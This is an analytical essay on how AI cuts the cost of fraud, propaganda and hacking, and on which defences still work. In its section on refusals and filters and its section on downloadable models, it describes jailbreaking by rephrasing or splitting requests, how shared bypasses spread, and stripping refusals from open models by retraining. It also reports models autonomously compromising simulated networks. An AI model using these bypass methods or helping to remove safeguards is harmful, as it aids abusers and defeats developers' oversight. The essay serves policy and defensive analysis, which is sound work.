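Running many personas used to take a large staff. Marat Burkhard, a former employee of the Internet Research Agency, told Radio Free Europe in 2015 that the quota was 135 comments per twelve-hour shift. A thousand personas that each post 20 comments a day would need about 148 such shifts, or $5,900 a day at $40 a shift. Suppose a language model reads 1,500 words of discussion before writing each 100-word comment, at $1 per million words read and $5 per million words written. The same 20,000 comments would then cost $40 a day.

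AI-written comments can also be persuasive. Between late 2024 and early 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly used 13 accounts to post them on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Their draft paper reported that the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human commenters did. The researchers left the draft unpublished after an outcry over the lack of consent. Also, people who ask to hear counterarguments are easier to persuade than most voters.

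The effort needed to imitate a person live has probably fallen by the largest factor. In April 2025 Palo Alto Networks, a security company, asked a researcher with no experience of image manipulation to create a fake face that would work in a video interview. The researcher did it in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer. Voices are even easier to fake. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products that year and paid no more than $5 for any of them. Four had no real check that the speaker had agreed. In an experiment by Sarah Barrington and colleagues, listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time.

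Far more people today could therefore produce a video call like the one that reassured the Arup employee. The gang also needed to know whom to imitate and needed five bank accounts to receive the money. AI may help with finding whom to imitate, but it does little to help with getting the accounts.

### Novices and experts

Skill is harder to price than labour because an amateur often couldn't buy it at all. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that the Anthropic model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The model also finished a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours, which at $100 an hour is $2,000 of skilled work.

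The results suggest that the gap between amateurs and mid-level hackers will narrow, because a user who only has to name a target needs little skill of their own. They don't establish CyberScoop's conclusion that the gap has already narrowed, because the model worked alone and the institute's labels, which run from "non-expert" to "expert", describe how hard a task is. A direct test would give the same model to novices and professionals and compare how far each group got.

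Writing an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break in, is one of the scarcest of these skills. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) gave several models 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to take full control of that part. No other model did so under the same conditions. On a set of 898 flaws, with two hours for each, it succeeded 157 times and an earlier Anthropic model 15 times. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, expected in May that models this capable would be widely available within six to twelve months, and that exploit writing would then need far less expertise.

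A few real criminals have also gotten most of their skill from AI. In August 2025, Anthropic described someone who charged $400 to $1,200 for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller apparently couldn't have written a working version without Anthropic's model.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers use programs written for security testers, which let an AI model search a network and try one weakness after another. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use one of these programs, Artex. The NCSC said the programs exploit no new kinds of weakness and offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. But they are fast, thorough and cheap to run, so they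 find forgotten passwords that a human attacker would be too busy to look for.

### A simulated break-in for $168

The best measurement of cost comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which tested models on a simulated company network with stronger security than the one in the April test. The designers of the network, called Zero Energy, did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model had to find its own.

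| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

The costs and times are from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took the five hours mentioned in the title and cost about $50. The median cost fell by 61% from one model to its successor.

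Several conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that make the models' public versions refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security staff watching it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, as if an attacker had already gained a foothold inside, though the models had no passwords. The network was smaller than most real ones and had no cloud systems or everyday users, so there was less to search but also fewer mistakes to exploit.

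Attacking a real company would cost more than the $168 run in the test, because the attacker would also have to get inside, avoid the security team and turn the access into money. But even if these steps multiplied the cost by 20, to about $3,400, many companies hold data for which a criminal could demand more than that.

Cheaper exploits also expose targets that weren't worth attacking before. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, summarises a 2025 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which calculates an attacker's profit as the yield per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw. Suppose each victim yields $1 and an exploit costs $50,000. Attacking a program with a million users would earn $950,000, while attacking one with 5,000 users would lose $45,000. If the exploit cost $500, attacking the smaller program would earn $4,500. Makers of niche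 software have relied on the high cost of exploits for protection, often without knowing it.

### When the cost falls tenfold

When an attempt costs less, the motivation threshold falls in proportion. In the earlier payment service example, 931 of 1,000 abusers gave up when checks raised the cost of an attempt from $100 to $1,000. Suppose AI now handles most of the work of passing those checks. The table gives the results for a = 1.16. The last column assumes instead that every abuser does $725 of harm, which gives the same original total.

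| Cost of an attempt | People who try | Losses if victims lose what abusers gain | Losses if every abuser does equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 69 | $502,000 | $50,000 |
| $500 | 155 | $560,000 | $112,000 |
| $200 | 448 | $649,000 | $324,000 |
| $100 | 1,000 | $725,000 | $725,000 |

A tenfold fall in cost brings back all 931 people who had given up. The 69 high-stakes adversaries had never given up, and AI only saves them $900 each. Protection against casual abuse therefore disappears first, even if professionals are the first to use the new tools.

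How much this matters depends on the kind of abuse. In the fraud case, the number of abusers rises more than fourteenfold, but losses rise by only 44%. In other kinds of abuse, most clearly sexual deepfakes of classmates, a casual abuser can do as much damage as anyone else, so total damage rises in proportion to the number of abusers.

Casual abusers won't all come back at once, because a $5 tool that takes an afternoon to set up is still the kind of inconvenience Alexander described. They will return in large numbers when somebody packages the tool as an app.

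The table is also based on one attempt per person. If the 69 who remain use AI to make ten times as many attempts at the same success rate, their victims lose about $5 million, and the losses caused by returning casual abusers are small by comparison. Some fraud groups may be able to do this, but only if they can also find ten times as many money mules and suitable victims. State agencies with a single target gain less because they already had enough people to attack it.

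### Refusals and filters

Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to block any that get through. These are effort-based barriers too. A user can try to get around them, which is called jailbreaking, by rephrasing a request, splitting it into parts or hiding its purpose, and may succeed after enough attempts.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, at least one of ten tries would get past Sol more than 99% of the time and past Astra 59% of the time. In practice the tries aren't independent, and a user who makes ten may attract attention. OpenAI monitors conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so it can respond to repeated attempts.

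Stronger filters take much more effort to defeat. In early 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a set of filters that guarded a model against questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 participants, who spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total, four got through every level. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took ten minutes to find a general bypass of the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. They found a general bypass in every system they tested.

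Seven hours of expert work to find a bypass might cost $700. Someone who needs the bypass only once has to pay the full amount or have the skill to do the work alone. If the inventor shares it with a thousand people, the cost comes to 70 cents each, and they can all use it until the developer notices and blocks it. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing so that old bypasses don't start working again.

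Developers' policies make it fairly clear that these barriers are meant for novices. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 because of the risk that a model would help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework from the same spring defined its "High" level of biological risk by whether a model could meaningfully help novices. A state weapons programme has its own scientists and needs the model less. But a novice is not necessarily a casual abuser. Someone who wants to kill thousands of people may know little biology and still be willing to spend months on the attempt, and refusals are weakest against someone that patient.

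For hacking, the concern now extends to experts. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest level, partly because the model can plan and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target by itself. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released it with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and offers a more permissive version only to security professionals it has vetted. A criminal can still try to steal or rent a vetted account, so this barrier also depends on ordinary login security.

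### From bypass effort to expected harm

A refusal rate doesn't tell a developer how much harm its safeguards prevent. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and has three main steps:

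1. The developer pays skilled testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and records how much effort each success takes.
2. It puts this effort into a model of how many people would attempt serious misuse, how long they would persist, and how much more often they would succeed with the assistant's help than without it.
3. It multiplies the extra successes by the harm that each would do, and compares the result with the level of risk it has decided to accept.

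The second step applies the threshold model to time instead of money. Suppose 1,000 people a year would attempt a crime. Without the assistant, 2% succeed, and with its full help, 10% do, so an assistant with no safeguards adds 80 successes. Suppose also that getting past the safeguards takes 30 hours and that only 5% of these people would spend that long. Fifty people then get the assistant's help, which adds four successes. If each success does $1 million of damage, the safeguards reduce the added harm from $80 million to $4 million a year.

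If somebody then publishes a bypass that takes an hour, and 60% of people would spend an hour, the added harm is $48 million a year for as long as the bypass works. If the developer blocks it within a week, the added harm is only about 2% of that, or a little under $1 million. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing after release and to update the estimate whenever the effort required changes.

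The weak point is the estimate of how long people persist. Testers can measure the 30 hours, but they can't run an experiment to find out how many would-be criminals would keep trying for that long. If 15% rather than 5% of them would, the added harm triples. The simple version above also assumes that those who persist are no more capable than the rest. If they are twice as likely to succeed, or choose targets worth ten times as much, the safeguards prevent a much smaller share of the harm, as in the Pareto example. A careful developer could test the conclusion under several such assumptions and publish the result that makes the safeguards look worst.

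### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer then can't monitor users, close accounts or withdraw the model, and users can retrain it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the refusals from one of Meta's largest open models for less than $200. Only one person has to pay for the retraining, because anyone can then download the altered version.

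An abuser will take whichever path is cheaper. If getting past a commercial model's filters costs $700 and an altered open model does the job for $50, the threshold depends on the $50 option, and doubling the strength of the filters doesn't change it. Micah Musser reached the same conclusion about propaganda in a 2023 cost model, finding that language models could cut the cost of writing content by up to 70% and that a company's monitoring imposes little cost on propagandists who can switch to an open model. The NCSC's account of this autumn's attacks fits the prediction. Martin reports that attackers combined the testing programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models without authorisation.

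Filters on commercial models still matter when those models are better than the open ones. The institute's *Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind in late 2025. During that time, filters on the best model work like one of Felten's safes, which only has to hold until its contents lose their value. Anthropic used this delay in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could secure the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

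The publisher of an open model can make misuse harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this for biological weapons in 2025, and their model resisted far more retraining than one trained only to refuse. But the model could still use the missing information if a user supplied it. The method is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of the knowledge an attacker needs is ordinary programming.

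### Cheaper detection and repair

AI also reduces the effort of defence. Language models can detect phishing emails as well as write them. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, the best model recognised well over 90% of phishing emails with few false alarms. Software can now find and repair flaws in code without human help. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the teams' programs searched large bodies of code and together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, and fixed 43. The average cost was $152 per task.

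The effect is visible in real software. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Like a bypass, a repair can be made once and used by everyone. For this reason, Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, though it warns that the transition may be tumultuous.

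However, a fix protects only those who install it, and it also shows attackers where the flaw was. In the browser test, Cheng and colleagues gave each model both the flawed version and the fix, which is roughly what an attacker gets when a company publishes an update. Faster repair may therefore make things worse for a hospital that updates its computers twice a year. The Shostack + Friends Blog also argues that finding flaws is speeding up much more than fixing them.

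Defenders are also less free to experiment. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that attackers could put AI to work more easily. An attacker can usually try again if a program makes a mistake, but a company has a serious problem if its automatic defences wrongly shut down its payment system. For months there was no sign of a rise in attacks to match the record number of fixes, and officials were still saying so on 3 November. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks, which it dated to September.

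The NCSC also said that good basic security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen, and that the attackers' programs are noisy and so easy to detect. AI models seem to be improving more slowly at stealth than at other skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September report by the security company Irregular, reports that the model had a 100% success rate in simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a 52% success rate in evading detection, up from 51%. No security team was trying to detect the models that beat Zero Energy.

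Some technical defences have also held. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over the internet, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to break in remotely through any of them. The kernel has several layers of protection, and a flaw in one wasn't enough to get through the rest. Mythos Preview did succeed when it already had an ordinary user's access to the machine.

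## What works against adversaries who will pay the cost?

AI can write a thousand scam emails for a few dollars, but the gang that sends them still needs a bank account to receive the money. Even an adversary who can put in almost any amount of effort may depend on a few resources that take weeks to replace, or on companies that could stop the abuse if they had a reason to, and defenders have targeted both.

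### Three banks behind the spam

Spam earns money only if customers can pay for what it advertises. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the trade from email to delivery. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam in 2010 and ordered drugs, replica watches and counterfeit software from the shops behind them. Three banks handled the card payments for over 95% of the advertised goods.

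| What a spam shop needs | Share of the largest supplier | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|
| A web address | Almost 40% | Under $1 in bulk, and a few minutes |
| A web server | Just over 10% | A hijacked computer, for 20 cents or less |
| Card payments | Over 60% | Days or weeks of paperwork with a new bank |

A shop that loses its address can buy another almost at once, so registrars are a weaker chokepoint than banks, even though one registrar sold 40% of the addresses. Few banks knowingly accept sellers this risky, and those that do commonly hold back 10% of the seller's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. If a shop takes $1 million a month, its bank may be holding $600,000 when the account closes, and the shop can lose all of it.

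Card networks began to act on this in 2011. Owners of drug and software brands bought goods undercover, the network identified the bank behind each sale, and the bank faced fines if it kept the seller. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes for two years and found that the targeted account usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. They then checked where each programme's next sale went.

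| After an account went out of use | With a complaint (48 accounts) | Without a complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Next sale through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Next sale through another bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further successful sale | 21% | 18% |

Most sellers found another bank, and complaints hardly changed the share that stopped altogether. The exception was counterfeit software, where sales ended after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 accounts that drew no complaint. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages support them. In late 2011 one programme told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. Soon afterwards a participant in a Russian-language forum wrote that every such software programme had closed. McCoy and colleagues think this campaign succeeded because it covered all the software sellers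 and pursued each new account they opened. Complaints against the larger and richer drug trade were patchier, and most of those sellers survived.

The survivors tried to keep undercover buyers out. Some telephoned new customers, and others demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. Most of the customers facing these effort-based barriers were casual. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Other sellers served existing customers only, although repeat orders made up 30% of sales at the programmes an earlier study examined.

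Similar pressure has worked on booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that action against booters' payment accounts limited what the operators could do and made accepting payments riskier.

Cryptocurrency has weakened this approach, but more for some crimes than others. Someone who wants cheap tablets may give up if the shop doesn't take cards. But a company locked out of its files by an extortionist will learn to buy bitcoin within a day, and an investment scammer can present buying cryptocurrency as part of the investment. Losing access to card networks therefore hurts criminals with impatient customers much more than extortionists and investment scammers.

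Cryptocurrency has chokepoints too, because criminals eventually want ordinary money and need exchanges or launderers to get it. In May 2025 the US Treasury moved to cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that it accused of laundering at least $4 billion since 2021. That same month, Telegram closed the channels of Huione's marketplace, where scammers hired money launderers. According to Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, much of the trade soon moved to another Telegram marketplace that Huione partly owned. As with the drug sellers' banks, closing one supplier did little while another would still take the business.

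### Making banks pay for fraud

A bank is well placed to stop a fraudulent transfer, but it has less reason to spend money on it if the customer bears the loss. Britain's banks used to refund victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members refunded 68% of what their customers lost to authorised payment scams, while most firms outside it refunded 17%. Since October 2024 banks have had to refund most victims of domestic scams, up to £85,000 per claim and usually within five business days. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund.

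Suppose detection software costs a bank £1 million a year and would prevent £3 million of its customers' losses. A bank that refunds 17% of losses would save only £510,000, so it won't buy the software. If it has to refund 88% and recovers half of that from the receiving banks, it would save £1.32 million, which is more than the software costs. If the software cost £2 million a year, the bank still wouldn't buy it, even though it would prevent more loss than it costs, because much of the benefit would go to customers and other banks.

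The rule made the biggest difference to receiving banks, which had rarely paid anything before. Some of their customers are money mules, and Herley thinks a shortage of mules is what limits online theft. A bank that pays half of every refund has a direct reason to find and close mule accounts.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that the policies added £44 million to £56 million a year to banks' costs, of which £31 million to £42 million went on detecting and preventing fraud. One firm outside the old code said it bought new detection models and began holding risky payments after a review led by its chief executive. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

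In the rule's first year, the value of domestic transfer scams was £73 million, or about 21%, lower than in 2023. The five receiving banks with the highest fraud rates cut them by between 52% and 94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by more than 23%. One would expect this if the banks with the most to pay worked hardest to reduce fraud. But the rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison, and banks with unusually bad figures in one year often improve somewhat by chance in the next.

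UK Finance (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion, reporting that authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025. It counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date and included only those that victims reported within six months. Both figures can be right, because many claims that banks closed in 2025 came from scams that began before the rule.

The six-month limit leaves out many of the scams that matter most here. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, according to a firm that handles their claims. The 21% fall is therefore mainly evidence about quicker and usually smaller scams, and it is too early to know whether liability works against gangs that spend months on one victim. Authorised losses rose again in the first half of 2026. Old scams reported late could explain much of that rise, but that explanation will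 be less plausible if claims keep rising through 2027.

Some fraud also moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, though they were already growing before the rule.

Whether the policy was worth its cost depends heavily on displacement. The £73 million fall exceeds the banks' extra costs by £17 million to £29 million. Including scams that victims hadn't yet reported might add £18 million to that gain. If the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, £39 million would then be subtracted, leaving between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics thinks the true result is better, since fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

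Early evidence gives little support to the common objection that refunds make customers careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks rejected only 3% of claims in the first 18 months because the customer had taken too little care, though some banks find that test hard to apply. In January 2025 only 24% of consumers knew about the refund rule, and the rest could hardly have taken more risks because of it.

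### Making platforms pay

Two-thirds of British authorised payment scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026), but the platforms pay none of the mandatory refunds. They may also profit from the scams. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. Even a much smaller share would give a platform a financial reason to be lenient with suspicious advertisers.

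Deciding what a platform should owe is harder. Lewis Silkin's *European Parliament and Council agree new rules on payment services* (2025) describes the British debate, in which one difficulty is that enabling a fraud differs from carrying it out. A victim may see a fake advertisement on one platform, talk to the scammer on another and pay through two banks. Splitting the loss equally among them would be simple, but a messaging service that can't read its users' messages would pay as much as the company that sold the advertisement.

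The European Union has settled on a narrower rule. Banks will have to refund customers tricked by a criminal posing as the bank, provided the victim tells the police and the bank, according to the law firm William Fry. The receiving bank must freeze payments it finds suspicious. A platform that was told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will owe money to a bank that has refunded a victim. In the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, René Repasi, who negotiated the regulation for Parliament, called the platform rule a win.

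None of this was law at the start of November 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, had approved its text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October. Parliament still had to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

Scammers can easily adapt to the platform rule. If an advertisement runs for two days and the first complaint arrives on the third, the platform owes nothing for the victims the advertisement has already reached. The scammer can then post a new advertisement from a new account. Companies that advertise financial services on very large platforms will have to show that they have permission to offer them. This provision may do more, because it applies before anyone sees the advertisement. Bank-impersonation refunds also exclude most fake investments, because the customer knows the payment is going to someone other than the bank.

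### Arrests, takedowns and sanctions

Many criminals rent their tools from a few specialists, so police can affect thousands of attacks by closing one supplier. The best evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. In a 2019 study, Ben Collier and colleagues compared five years of attack records with the dates of police action. Closing a single service reduced attacks only briefly. When a large hacking forum shut its booter market, attacks fell worldwide for 13 weeks. An FBI operation against 15 sites in December 2018 cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

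An operation of that size once a year would lower the annual number of attacks by only about 6%. To keep attacks a third lower, police would have to repeat it about every ten weeks, and suppliers would have to be as unprepared each time as they were the first time. Britain's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper method, buying search advertisements that told people looking for booters that using one was illegal. British attacks levelled off during the campaign while American attacks kept growing. Many booter customers are teenagers who want to win a game, so the result is probably better evidence about casual abusers than about committed ones.

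Sellers of fake accounts recovered faster. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants and used them to work out how the sellers registered accounts in bulk. Twitter then suspended millions of accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts arrived suspended, but within two weeks only 50% did. The sellers did not change their prices, so at about four cents per account, a working one cost roughly 42 cents at first and 8 cents two weeks later.

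Phishing kits have a similar market. In April 2024 police in 19 countries acted against LabHost, a service that rented out ready-made fake login pages, and arrested 37 people. Its customers had set up some 40,000 fraudulent sites. British police sent 800 of those customers personalized videos describing what investigators knew about them. This may well have scared off customers who only wanted an easy income. Others could rent a rival kit, so closing LabHost surely reduced phishing by less than LabHost's share of it.

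Scam compounds take longer to rebuild than websites, but their owners have far more money. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity and fuel to scam centres across the border in Myanmar, and armed groups there released about 7,000 workers. By October, satellite pictures published by Agence France-Presse showed new buildings going up and satellite internet dishes on the roofs. Myanmar's army then raided KK Park, one of the largest compounds, and more than 1,500 people fled to Thailand. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime had warned in the spring that pressure in Southeast Asia was spreading the industry to Africa, South America and the Pacific.

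Taking the owners' money may have a more lasting effect. In October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Prince Group, another Cambodian conglomerate, and American prosecutors sought to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, from its chairman, Chen Zhi. Prince Group denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China. Very few gangs could replace that much money, whereas replacing a seized web address costs $10. But such cases take years to investigate, and other groups can hire the same recruiters and rent similar buildings.

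### What friction can still do

An effort-based barrier can reduce the harm from people it doesn't deter, because even a rich organisation has limited staff and time. Suppose a scam worker has 200 hours a month and each victim takes 40, so the worker can defraud five people a month. If the bank's questions and phone calls force the worker to spend another ten hours coaching each victim, the number falls to four, whereas a two-minute warning would barely change it. Losses drop by 20% although no scammer has given up. The gang can hire more workers, but it pays 25% more in wages for each victim.

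Friction can also make abuse easier to notice. Suppose one payment in a thousand is a scam, and a bank asks customers what each payment is for. If 5% of honest customers and 60% of victims give an answer that doesn't fit the payment, about 1.2% of those answers come from victims. That is twelve times the rate among all payments, which makes it practical for bank staff to phone these customers. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often have to talk a victim out of believing the scammer, which they call "breaking the spell". Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, which gives those staff time to call.

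Such measures may work only until criminals adjust. Princeton CITP's *Stopgap Security*, which Felten wrote after the post on speedbumps, gives three rules for choosing them:

1. **Weigh the cost over the measure's whole life.** A measure that will work for six months has to be cheap and quick to introduce. It should also be easy to remove, unlike a requirement that all future devices remain compatible with it.
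2. **Vary the type of tactic.** An adversary who gets past one measure may have defeated every similar one. A phishing page that relays a text-message code can relay a code from an email or an app just as easily, so a bank that switches between them gains very little. A security key works differently and stops the relay.
3. **Expect adversaries to go around.** They rarely attack a measure directly, so extra strength may be wasted money. Felten compared a stopgap to an oil slick thrown in front of a pursuer, where the quality of the oil hardly matters.

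Publishers who remove Denuvo a few months after a game's launch follow the rule on lifetime cost. Fake investment funds get around the British name check without defeating it.

### Checks that rise with the risk

A bank that telephoned every customer about every payment would stop more fraud, but at an absurd cost. A check is worth making if

chance of fraud × amount × share of frauds the check stops > cost of the check

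Frontier Economics found that scams took £116 of every £1 million sent in the rule's first year, so the average expected loss on a £20,000 transfer is £2.32. If a call to the customer costs £15 and stops 40% of scams, it saves about 93p on average and isn't worth making. But the risk is higher if the customer has never paid this recipient before, is moving most of their savings and has just installed a program that lets somebody else control their computer. If such payments are 50 times as risky as average, the call saves about £46. For a £500 payment with the same warning signs, it would save £1.16, so an automatic question is enough.

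Some British banks have replaced fixed limits with checks that depend on the type of scam, the amount and the customer. Fraudsters respond by splitting payments. UK Finance says victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise they have been scammed. A bank that checks only single payments above £5,000 will miss ten payments of £2,000, so it should add up what a customer has recently sent to each new recipient. The scammer can then spread the payments over several recipients, but this requires more mule accounts.

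### What honest users pay

Frontier Economics found that the extra friction fell mainly on risky payments and customers, with little sign of wider harm, but it didn't estimate the value of customers' time. Britain's main transfer system carries roughly five billion payments a year. Adding ten seconds to each would take about 14 million hours, worth £167 million at £12 an hour, which is more than twice the £73 million fall in scams. Limiting the delay to one payment in fifty would reduce the cost to about £3 million.

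Banks and platforms don't lose that time themselves, so they may choose checks that cost more overall than they save. Similarly, Princeton CITP's *Regulating Stopgap Security* argues that bad choices become much more likely when a regulation shifts a measure's long-term cost away from whoever chose it. Refund rules can ease this problem or worsen it. A bank that pays for fraud but not for inconvenience has a reason to block too many payments or turn away customers who look risky.

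An average also obscures the people who can't pass a check at all. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. They can't register a SIM card or open an account where the law requires a document. A fraud group, however, can buy a registered card from somebody else, and an intelligence agency can easily afford the $5 or so that a fake account costs under Japan's identity rules. Other people have documents but good reasons not to show them, such as a woman hiding from a violent former partner or an employee who wants to report a crime by their employer.

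From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post comments, in the hope of reducing abuse. According to the government's own figures, the share of malicious comments fell from 13.9% to 13.0%. Daegon Cho and Alessandro Acquisti found a larger fall in swearing, but mostly among people who had posted only one or two comments, while heavy commenters hardly changed. Meanwhile, websites had accumulated a great deal of personal data, and in 2011 hackers stole the details of 35 million users from two of them, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down in 2012, finding too little public benefit to justify the restriction on speech.
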